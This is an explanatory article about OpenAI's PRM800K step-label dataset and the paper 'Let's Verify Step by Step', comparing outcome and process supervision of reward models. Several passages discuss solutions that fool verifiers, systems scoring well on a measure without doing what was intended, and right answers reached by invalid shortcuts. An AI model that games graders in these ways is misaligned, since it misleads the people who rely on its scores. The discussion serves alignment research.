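# OpenAI's PRM800K dataset and the paper "Let's Verify Step by Step"

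## Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

PRM800K is a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements, each on one step of a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. OpenAI released it in May 2023 together with the experiments in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). The experiments compare two methods of teaching a model to tell good solutions from bad ones. One method shows the model whether the final answer was right, and the other shows it which steps were right. The paper also argues that feedback on steps makes AI systems safer, which is why a dataset of high-school competition problems appears in the literature on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

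### Many attempts, one answer

A language model can answer an arithmetic question immediately or write out its working first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this working a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the answer. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked in the usual way how many apples it has, the model answered 27. When the prompt included a worked example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

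Language models produce text partly by chance, so a hundred requests for a solution to the same problem yield a hundred chains of thought, some sound and some not. Majority voting chooses the most common final answer among them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoned that correct solutions tend to agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, without extra training. But voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If 3 of 100 attempts at a hard problem are correct and 40 share the same wrong answer, the vote returns that wrong answer, however clear the three correct solutions are.

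Best-of-N can help in such a case by sampling N solutions, scoring each with a second model, called a reward model, and keeping the solution with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) applied this method at OpenAI with N = 100. The paper called the reward model a "verifier" and also introduced GSM8K. Accuracy rose until N reached about 400 and then began to fall, which the paper attributes to solutions that fool the verifier. Sampling more solutions produces more good ones, but also more bad ones that happen to score well, so the quality of the reward model limits how well the method works.

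### Right answers from wrong steps

How should a reward model learn what a good solution looks like? Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result only. A reward model that learns from it, by predicting whether a whole solution is correct, is an outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning, and a process-supervised reward model, or PRM, predicts whether each step is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, put the difference in symbols. For a problem $p$ and a solution $\tau$ with steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, an ORM computes one number,

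$$r = R_\theta(p, \tau),$$

while a PRM computes a number for every step, given the steps before it:

$$r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i).$$

Outcome supervision is cheap wherever an answer key exists, because a program can compare each final answer with the key. No comparable program existed for steps, so OpenAI paid people to judge them.

In a talk about the work, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) used a toy problem to explain the benefit of paying for feedback on steps. The problem is x² = 4, and the solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. In an invented version that ignores the negative root, the solution says "to undo the square, divide by 2", computes 4 / 2, and reports x = 2. An answer check accepts this solution, but a step check rejects the division because the same rule applied to x² = 9 gives 4.5. If an ORM is trained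 on this solution, its training data includes invalid algebra labeled "correct".

How often a correct answer comes from faulty reasoning depends on the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found only two that were correct by coincidence. This is much more common on harder problems, even for recent models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) estimated that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers frontier models got credit for came from invalid shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. The share rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on HLE, a collection of very hard expert questions.

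A shortcut can be a fault even when no step is wrong, however. One of their problems asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Each of those steps can be correct, so a grader that checks line by line may well pass the solution. Judging steps fixes the flaw in the toy example, but it does not determine whether the overall method was the one the problem called for.

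### The idea before OpenAI's paper

The case for supervising process began as a general argument about safety, rather than one about mathematics. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that was building AI tools for reasoning, gives two reasons for it. First, some tasks, such as making thirty-year forecasts, have no usable outcome data because nobody can wait that long to grade the results. Second, where a measurable outcome exists, a capable enough system will eventually find ways to score well on the measure without doing what people wanted. The essay uses engineering as its model of good process. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen earlier copies work.

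Ought used "process" to mean more than grading each step of a solution. It proposed breaking long tasks into short ones that each make sense to a human, and training on each piece separately. Ought acknowledged in the essay that training the whole system end to end for a single metric can almost always produce better results on that metric. If process supervision reduces performance, developers will be tempted to drop it. That worry is the background to OpenAI's later claim that the safer method also performs better, at least in mathematics.

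*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

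The two kinds of reward model performed almost equally well on final answers. The researchers drew 96 solutions per problem and took a vote among them, weighted by the reward model's scores. The final-answer error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Trace error was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, but the raters disagreed often enough that this gap means little.

A larger difference appeared in the models that write the solutions. One was trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another was trained to imitate solutions written by humans. With majority voting, their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4% (these figures are also noisy). One of the answer-trained model's solutions resembles the toy example. The problem was to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he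 goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly computed six masks a day, wrote the nonsensical statement that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", then doubled the six to get the right answer, 12.

The ORM did well even though checking only final answers can let bad steps through. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels, which recorded only final answers, 77% of the time. They guessed that a model can learn to recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer, so training on outcomes taught the ORM to check steps anyway. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

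The two papers disagree about which kind of supervision needs less labelling. The DeepMind paper reports that outcome supervision reached a similar final-answer error with less label supervision, while "Let's Verify Step by Step" describes the same study as showing that process supervision needed less data. The answer depends largely on what one counts. A human writes one to four tokens (word fragments) for a final answer and hundreds for a full solution, so outcome supervision needs less writing. But the PRM trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, with 9,856 step labels in all, while the ORM trained on 96 samples for every training problem, so process supervision needed fewer labelled solutions. That second count leaves out the outcome labels that the PRM benefited from indirectly, because its training started from the ORM's parameters.

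### What OpenAI changed

Lightman and colleagues repeated DeepMind's comparison with a more capable model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more human feedback. They had about 800,000 step labels, compared with DeepMind's 9,856.

The problems came from MATH, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, each with a final answer that a program can check by exact match. The best system at its release solved 6.9% of them. The 500 problems that OpenAI had set aside for testing were still hard enough to distinguish between models in 2023, but they barely separate the top models now. The top three on the *MATH-500 Benchmark* results page, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, score 99.4%, 99.2%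 and 99.2%.

The large models in the study all start from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict the next token of text. It had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns such a model into an assistant by rewarding answers people like. The team trained it further on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of problems, solutions, mathematical discussion and synthetic data. To save computation in follow-up experiments, they built small models in a similar way, with about 200 times less compute in pretraining.

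One copy of the large model became the generator, the fixed model that writes the solutions. It needed to put one step on each line, so that people and reward models would have clear units to judge. To teach it this, the team prompted a model with a few examples, collected its solutions to MATH training problems, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained the base model on them for a single pass. The aim was the format and not new skill. (The filter was an answer check, so the generator's own lessons may have included some solutions of the x² = 4 kind.)

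After that the generator stayed the same. The team trained only reward models and never used them to improve the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and the reward model's scores shape what it learns. In the paper, "process supervision" means supervision of the reward model. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), makes this easy to miss because it says the method "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that humans endorse. No model that writes solutions was trained this way in these experiments. Lightman said so in his talk, and named the use of the data to train better solution-writers as an open question. Liu and colleagues, surveying later work, conclude that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting solutions when reliable step labels are available, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less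 clear.

The study evaluates a reward model by best-of-N, in which the generator writes N solutions to a test problem, the reward model picks one, and a program checks the final answer. A selected solution with a wrong step and a right answer therefore counts as a success. DeepMind's team had paid raters to measure that kind of failure, but OpenAI's headline comparison does not measure it. The comparison can show whether learning from steps makes a reward model better at finding right answers. This is a harder test for process supervision than it may sound, because the ORM is trained directly on whether final answers are right.

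### Turning step judgements into a score

Best-of-N needs one score per solution. The ORM is trained to predict, at every token, whether the solution is correct, as judged by its final answer. At test time, the prediction at the last token is used as the score because it is based on the whole solution.

The PRM makes its prediction at the end of each step, and a single pass over the solution yields all of them. Write $p_i$ for the probability it gives to step $i$ being correct. The score of a solution with $n$ steps is the product

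$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

which Lightman and colleagues define as the probability that every step is correct. Multiplying probabilities like this is not always legitimate, because errors in neighbouring steps are rarely independent. Here it makes sense for a reason that lies in the training data. The step labels stop at the first wrong step, so the PRM learns to judge each step after a run of acceptable ones. Its $p_i$ therefore estimates the chance that step $i$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and the product of such conditional probabilities is the probability that all the steps hold.

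If the PRM rates a solution's four steps at 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the product is about 0.17. The one bad step gives the whole solution a low score, as it should, and the individual ratings show which step it is. A simpler rule, taking the minimum, would give 0.20, which is nearly the same in this example.

The product and the minimum of the step scores can differ considerably on long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each have a product of about 0.67, and five steps at 0.98 have a product of about 0.90, although the minimum is 0.98 in both cases. The product also ranks five steps at 0.93 (about 0.70) above the twenty steps at 0.98. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Some of this bias is justified, since twenty steps offer more chances for error than five. But it is unfair when it depends on how a solution is divided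 into steps. If the generator spreads the same argument over twice as many lines, and the PRM scores each line slightly below 1, the product falls even though the mathematics has not changed.

The team tried both the product and the minimum of the step scores, counting the labelers' "neutral" verdict as either correct or incorrect. The four combinations scored within 0.8 percentage points of one another on the test problems, so the choice made little difference. The team chose the product and counted neutral steps as correct.

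## How people judged each step

OpenAI's labelers rated each step positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the usual format for PRM labels. "Let's Verify Step by Step" defines "neutral" differently in its main text and in its Appendix D.

| Rating | Main text | Appendix D |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (+1) | Correct and reasonable | Meets the standard for neutral and also makes progress towards the solution |
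| Neutral (0) | Ambiguous, for example subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion | Appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and easy to verify |
| Negative (−1) | Incorrect or unreasonable | Everything else |

In the main text, the neutral label marks doubtful steps. The team allowed it so that they could decide later whether to count such steps as correct. In Appendix D, a neutral step has passed every test of correctness, and its only fault is that it doesn't move the solution forward.

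The instructions OpenAI gave labelers for most of the project are much closer to the appendix. Labelers chose between "Great", "Okay" and "Bad", with "Unsure" for anything the instructions did not cover. A Great step had to be correct, fit what came before, take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, and be something a smart person might reasonably try. An Okay step was also correct and checkable, but it repeated something or made no progress. OpenAI illustrated the difference between Great and Okay with the problem of finding the last digit of 2^10000. A solution might list 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, noting each last digit. The first few lines are Great because they build evidence of a pattern. If the list continues without the solver noticing the pattern, the later lines are only Okay, and OpenAI let labelers decide where between 2^6 and 2^10 that change happens.

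Some hard cases get different labels under the two definitions. Suppose a solution to the same problem opens by proposing to multiply 2 by itself 10,000 times and read off the last digit. Under the main text's definition, this step is neutral because it is valid but a poor suggestion. Under the instructions it is Bad, because OpenAI told labelers to reject any step that proposes something unreasonable for the problem. Since the team counted neutral steps as correct, the PRM would learn to accept this step under the main text's definition but reject it under the instructions.

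A true statement could also get a −1. Labelers were told to mark a step Bad, as poorly explained, if they needed pencil and paper to check it. The $p_i$ in the PRM's score is therefore closer to the probability that a competent reader would find step $i$ true, sensible and quick to check than to the probability that the step is true.

A step could be rated Great even if it led in the wrong direction, as long as the dead end was not obvious. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts.

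Omissions were harder to label one step at a time. One of OpenAI's examples is the equation x² + x = 0. The solver rewrites it as x(x + 1) = 0, notes that if x is not 0 one can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. The first two steps contain no error, and labelers could rate both Great, or perhaps the second Okay. Only the answer is Bad, because the solver never returned to the case x = 0, although they could have done so at any point after the second step.

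### One labelled solution

OpenAI published one annotated record, from January 2023, as a guide to the dataset's format. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The generator's 16-step solution ends with the answer 320,000, which is impossible because no factor of 200,000 can be larger than 200,000. The correct answer is 40,000.

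The solution's first step restates the goal, and its second is a plan to factor both numbers into primes and look for common factors. The labeler rated both steps 0. OpenAI comments that the first step isn't incorrect but makes no progress. That step is also unambiguous, so its rating fits the appendix's definition of 0 rather than the main text's. Another labeler might well have rated the second step +1, because it gives the method that solves the problem.

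The third step is

$$200{,}000 = 2^5 \times 10^4 = 2^9 \times 5^4.$$

The first equality is wrong because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, though the second equality holds. The correct factorisation is 2⁶ × 5⁵. The labeler rated this step −1, and the remaining 13 steps of the solution got no rating.

The labeler also rated four alternative third steps that the model had proposed. Three got a 0, and the fourth got a −1 because it makes the same mistake using a factor tree. The whole job took about 278 seconds, or roughly 40 seconds for each of the seven ratings. The labeler may have spent some of that time on other tasks, since the instructions also asked labelers who found a mistake to rate how far the solution had got, review machine-written explanations of the mistake, and write their own if none was good enough.

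### Why the ratings stop at the first error

The unrated part of this solution shows one difficulty with rating steps after the first mistake. After that mistake, the model correctly works out the prime factorisation of 20!. It then takes the lowest power of each shared prime, which gives 2⁹ × 5⁴. This follows from the earlier lines, but it is not the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, so a labeler could defend rating the step either correct or incorrect. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) both keep OpenAI's rule of stopping at the first error because it is unclear what "correct" means after that point.

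Lightman and colleagues gave a different reason. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision, in which process supervision did not have too large an advantage in information. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback give the model the same information, that all the steps are right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake somewhere, and process supervision also shows where the first one is.

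A count of the possible labels makes the size of that advantage clearer. If neutral counts as correct, the labels on a solution with $n$ steps can take only $n + 1$ forms: the first error is at step 1, or at step 2, and so on up to step $n$, or there is no error. For the 16-step solution above, that is 17 possibilities, or at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits of information. An outcome label has two possibilities and carries at most 1 bit. If labelers had judged all 16 steps separately, there would have been 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible labellings and up to 16 bits. The rule shrinks the gap considerably, but the PRM still learns more from each incorrect solution. (The count leaves out ratings of alternative steps, which add more.)

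The team also argued that marking the first mistake takes hardly any more work than judging whether a solution is correct. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to read until the first mistake or the end anyway. This is a fair point about tasks without an answer key, but MATH has one.

### What labelers could see

Labelers saw the correct final answer to each problem but no reference solution. The team withheld the solution because it might have biased labelers towards one method. In the sample problem, the official solution factors 200,000 and then counts how many 2s and 5s 20! contains. A labeler who had just read it might have been less patient with a solution that factors 20! completely, although that works too. The team provided the answer because it sometimes helps labelers notice their own misunderstandings.

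A labeler who sees that a solution ends in 320,000 when the answer key has 40,000 knows before reading the steps that at least one is wrong. This makes the error easier to find and probably makes the labels more accurate, but it also means that the people providing process supervision had outcome information. Labelers would not have that help on tasks with no known answer, which are the tasks where Ought most wanted to use process supervision.

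An experiment that used a language model as the labeler suggests that such help can matter a lot. *VersaPRM* (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to label reasoning in law, biology and other fields. The prompt included the correct answer to each question and definitions of good, okay and bad steps adapted from OpenAI's. In a manual check, people agreed with 83% of the model's verdicts that a solution had no errors. When the researchers removed the definitions and the answer, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. For solutions marked as containing an error, it fell only from 70% to 62%. The check covered just 30 questions, and because the researchers removed both aids together, it does not show which one mattered more. Losing these aids would presumably affect people with mathematical training less.

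### Two phases of collection

In phase 1, labelers rated steps before the solution was complete. The model generated several candidates for the next step, and the labeler rated each one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If every candidate was negative, the labeler could write the step instead.

Phase 1 labeling often went badly. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress. Others kept producing negative steps, so a human had to step in repeatedly. The alternative steps were often nearly identical, and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, roughly 5% of the dataset.

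In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeler read each from the start until the first negative step. Only the step with the mistake still had alternatives, as in the sample record, and labelers no longer wrote steps of their own. OpenAI collected this data in ten rounds, which it called generations. For each round, it used the latest PRM to choose solutions, mostly ones with wrong answers.

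The change of method had a large effect on what the dataset contains:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

From phase 1 to phase 2, the share of solutions that ended correctly fell, while the share of correct steps rose. Phase 1 solutions usually ended well because labelers kept steering them back on course, but the alternatives they discarded lowered the share of correct steps. Most phase 2 solutions ended in a wrong answer, but many had good steps before the first bad one, and labelers stopped there, so later steps weren't counted. The combined share of solutions that ended correctly is so close to phase 2's that phase 1 can have supplied only a little over 1% of all solutions. Phase 1 solutions therefore had several times as many labels each as phase 2 solutions.

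PRM800K is named for its size after filtering. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and released all of them. For training, the team removed the labels it had used for quality control and those from tasks that a labeler could not finish, for example because the problem was broken or was taking too long. About 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman was rounding the unfiltered totals when he spoke of a million labels on 100,000 solutions.

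The large generator produced all these solutions, so the number of labels is a poor measure of the dataset's variety. The labels cover only one model's methods and mistakes on one collection of problems. Each problem has about six solutions on average, and each solution has about eleven labels.

### The labelers

In their acknowledgements, Lightman and colleagues thank the team at Scale, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers, and the many labelers who created the dataset. Lightman said that he and his colleagues spent a long time with OpenAI's human data staff, who organise data collection, working out how to recruit people. They ended up with mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's, at slightly higher pay.

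He expected recruitment to become harder as the mathematics did. Labelers have to be able to follow a solution, and few people can do that for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. When a mathematician asked about proofs, Lightman pointed out one advantage of step labels. A person can check the steps of a proof even though it has no final answer for a program to check.

OpenAI has since made this kind of recruitment ongoing. At a May 2024 event for its trainers, OpenAI told people who had signed up but not yet joined a project that it had them in its database and would contact them when a project needed their expertise. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* describes a role connecting the company's researchers with outside vendors and AI trainers.

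*The Skilled Workers Training AI to Take Their Jobs* (Meaker, 2024) describes a 25-year-old in Portugal, given the pseudonym Jay, who probably worked on PRM800K. Jay had studied physics and mathematics. In October 2022 he answered an advertisement for a mathematics expert, and his job was to tell an OpenAI model whether it was taking the right steps. The task and the date both fit PRM800K.

OpenAI has not published how many labelers there were, what they were paid or how many hours they worked in total. The nearest public pay rates come from Meaker, who found advertisements on Remotasks, Scale's platform for freelance workers, offering up to $40 an hour to an infectious disease expert and $32 to historians. Those rates are from 2024 and for other subjects, so they are a weak guide to what a mathematics student earned in 2022.

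Each record includes an anonymous code for the labeler and the time spent. Anyone can therefore estimate how many people did the labeling and how long it took by counting the distinct codes and adding up the times. If every solution had taken as long as the sample one, the total would be about 7,900 hours, or four people working full time for a year. This is only a rough guide to scale, because it extrapolates from a single record.

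### Checks on the labels

Before phase 2, each labeler had to pass a 30-question test. The researchers had marked in advance which steps could reasonably be called incorrect, and they admitted only people who agreed with these "gold" labels at least 75% of the time. In each generation, OpenAI also gave every labeler the same 10 to 20 quality-control problems to check whether their ratings still matched the gold labels.

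These checks compare labelers with the researchers. OpenAI has published no rate of agreement between labelers, although someone could calculate it for the quality-control questions, since every labeler answered the same ones. The rate would be useful to know because OpenAI told labelers that they need not be fully systematic about grey areas between the ratings, and a 75% threshold allows a good deal of disagreement. Disagreement between Great and Okay is harmless when both count as correct, but disagreement between Okay and Bad affects what the PRM learns and whether the later steps get any labels.

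Users of the dataset soon found labels they thought were wrong. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists two threads in which users question the correctness of the data. *VersaPRM* cites a discussion of this kind for its informal estimate that PRM800K is about 80% accurate, which appears beside an estimate for *VersaPRM*'s own data that counts whole solutions. If the 80% also refers to whole solutions, the individual labels are much more accurate than that. With ten labels per solution and independent errors, an accuracy of 98% per label would leave about 82% of solutions with no labelling mistake (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

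Even a low rate of labeling errors may matter for a model that learns from these labels. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this by flipping labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. PRMs that output a score directly, as OpenAI's did, were highly sensitive to the flips, while PRMs that write out a justification before judging a step were less affected. Random flips only roughly imitate human error, though, because a tired labeler is more likely to miss a subtle mistake than to reject a simple, correct sum. Real errors are therefore probably concentrated in the steps where a reward model most needs good labels.

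## Choosing what to label, and what the labels achieved

OpenAI used active learning to choose which solutions to label, which means selecting the examples whose labels are likely to improve the model most. It looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions, which the current PRM rated highly although their final answer was wrong. It did not use random solutions because they contain many obvious errors, and a PRM learns little from a label on a mistake it already detects.

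The PRM scores a solution by multiplying its step ratings, so a solution with a score of 0.8 has no step rated below 0.8. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the PRM rated that step at least 0.8. A labeler who marks it −1 corrects a confident mistake by the PRM.

### Ten rounds of selection

In each of the ten rounds of phase 2, the team sampled new solutions to each problem, ranked them with the latest PRM, and sent the highest-scoring wrong-answer solutions to the labelers. They then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. They tried selecting a fixed number of solutions per problem and a fixed number from the whole pool. The second method gives more labels to problems where wrong solutions score well. The labelers also received some correct solutions, either because the answer-checking program had misgraded them or because the team had added them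 on purpose.

The highest-scoring wrong solution to a problem could still have a low score. The solution about 20! and 200,000 comes from a late round, and the PRM gave it a score of only about 0.011. By then, the PRM may have scored every wrong solution to that problem close to zero.

### Where the factor of 2.6 comes from

OpenAI never compared its method of choosing solutions for human labeling with random selection, because a second round of labeling on that scale would have cost too much. The paper estimates that active learning makes process supervision 2.6 times more data-efficient, but that figure comes from a separate experiment with small models, in which the large PRM provided the labels instead of people.

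The team first trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem, then used it once to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They built training sets of different sizes from these solutions. In each set, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the selector rated most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM labelled the chosen solutions, and the team trained a new small PRM on each set. They compared these PRMs with small PRMs trained on random solutions, and fitted a line to each series of results. They estimated from the slopes that random selection needs about 2.6 times as much data for the same improvement. The PRM trained on the largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the fitted line. The team's best explanation is that this set lacked variety, since 200 solutions are already a fifth of the pool.

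In the human project, unlike in this small experiment, the team retrained the PRM after every round. When they tried retraining the selector in the experiment, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help but acknowledged that they had no concrete evidence for it.

The large PRM applies the same standard every time, while people probably make more mistakes on solutions chosen because they are misleading. If so, the gain with human labelers would be smaller than 2.6.

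*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* later tested a different selection rule, which needs no answer key. Its PRM has several output heads that each rate every step, and it selects a solution if the ratings disagree or their average is not close to 0 or 1. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this rule needed half as many labels as random selection to reach the same error-finding score. This supports the general idea of choosing what to label, but the labels again came from a model.

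### The main comparison

The main test used the 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems and the ORM for 72.4%, while majority voting reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions and held at every level of difficulty, measured by how often the generator solved each problem. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy, but not the PRM's, fell slightly as the number of solutions rose. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same effect with their verifier.

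One problem is to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which is −√3. The generator solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly two of the 1,860, so a majority vote would almost certainly have missed the answer. The PRM ranked a correct solution highest.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" also includes cases where the PRM failed. In one, it missed an error in a solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 5 favourable outcomes out of 30 and answers 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because two of Bob's six balls are the colour Alice gave him and returning either one works.

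The six-point gap between the PRM and the ORM can't be attributed to step feedback alone, because the two models were trained on different solutions. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as PRM800K, while the PRM learned from a smaller set that the team had selected for difficulty. PRM800K's solutions were poorly suited to training the ORM because most have wrong answers. The team tried adding random solutions to balance the set, but this did not improve the ORM. The ORM's labels also came from an answer check, which passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, such as solving x² = 4 by dividing 4 by 2.

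### Three kinds of supervision on the same solutions

To separate these effects, the team trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with between 1 and 200 per problem. Only the labels differed:

| Supervision | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Outcome, by answer check | Whether the final answer is right |
| Outcome, by the large PRM | Whether the large PRM accepts every step |
| Process, by the large PRM | The large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first rejected one |

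The large PRM marked a step as incorrect if it gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%. When each reward model chose among 500 solutions, those trained with process supervision did best at every training set size. Models trained on the large PRM's outcome labels did noticeably better than those trained on labels from checking final answers.

Process supervision outperforms outcome supervision with either kind of outcome label. The gap between the two kinds of outcome label shows the harm done by right answers with wrong reasoning. The gap between process supervision and the large PRM's outcome labels shows the benefit of knowing where the first error is, since the large PRM's process and outcome labels rest on the same judgements. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant baseline, because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers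 with wrong reasoning, but they invite readers to decide for themselves.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes this to credit assignment, the task of working out which part of a solution made it fail. Nearly every solution to a hard problem fails, so the label "incorrect" adds almost no information, about 0.001 bits if 99.9% of attempts fail (−log₂ 0.999). The position of the first error is still informative, because different attempts go wrong in different places.

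The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found process and outcome supervision about equal on final answers. In OpenAI's results, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and DeepMind had fewer than 10,000 step labels. The experiment's main weakness is that a model supplied all the process labels, so it shows only how well step feedback works when the labeler is very consistent.

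### New exam questions and possible contamination

The team also tested the large models on recent American exams, with 100 solutions per question. These were AP exams, which cover first-year university material, and the AMC 10 and 12, which are high-school mathematics competitions.

| Exam (questions) | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
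| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM led on every exam, including two subjects outside mathematics. The ORM beat majority voting overall only because of the AMC questions, and did worse than voting on all three AP exams. (The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234.)

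These exams matter because the generator may have been trained on some of the MATH test problems. People discuss them online, and GPT-4's training data may have included those discussions. Lightman and colleagues removed MATH problems from their own additional training data by matching text, but this method misses rephrased versions. They report that they saw no clear signs of memorisation, and that the PRM often found correct solutions to problems the generator rarely solved. They add that contamination should affect all three methods similarly, which would leave the ranking intact even if the scores were slightly too high. The exams are the best evidence for this, because the PRM still performed best on them even though they came out after the team had compiled the pretraining data.

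MATH originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the labelling grew, the team worried about overfitting to the training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept 500, chosen at random, for testing. Researchers now use these 500 as a benchmark called MATH-500.

The top models now score above 99%, far higher than the 2023 scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a single attempt per problem. OpenAI's system scored about the same using GPT-4, 1,860 attempts per problem and a PRM.

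### Finding the wrong step

Lightman and colleagues call their PRM "more reliable" because it picks right answers more often. Reliability can also mean locating errors, which best-of-N does not measure. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. The model being tested has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions. At least three had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of five experts agreed.

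The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy $a$ on solutions with an error and its accuracy $b$ on solutions without one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that never reports an error gets $a = 0$, so it scores 0. On the MATH part of the test, a PRM trained on PRM800K found the first error in 48.0% of solutions with errors and accepted 90.1% of solutions without errors, for an F1 of 62.6.

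*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used this test to compare human labels with two cheaper kinds. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind. One of the cheaper kinds came from a larger language model that judged the steps. The other, Monte Carlo labels, depends on how often continuations from a step reach the right answer. Here the team sampled eight continuations and counted the step as correct if at least one succeeded.

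| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

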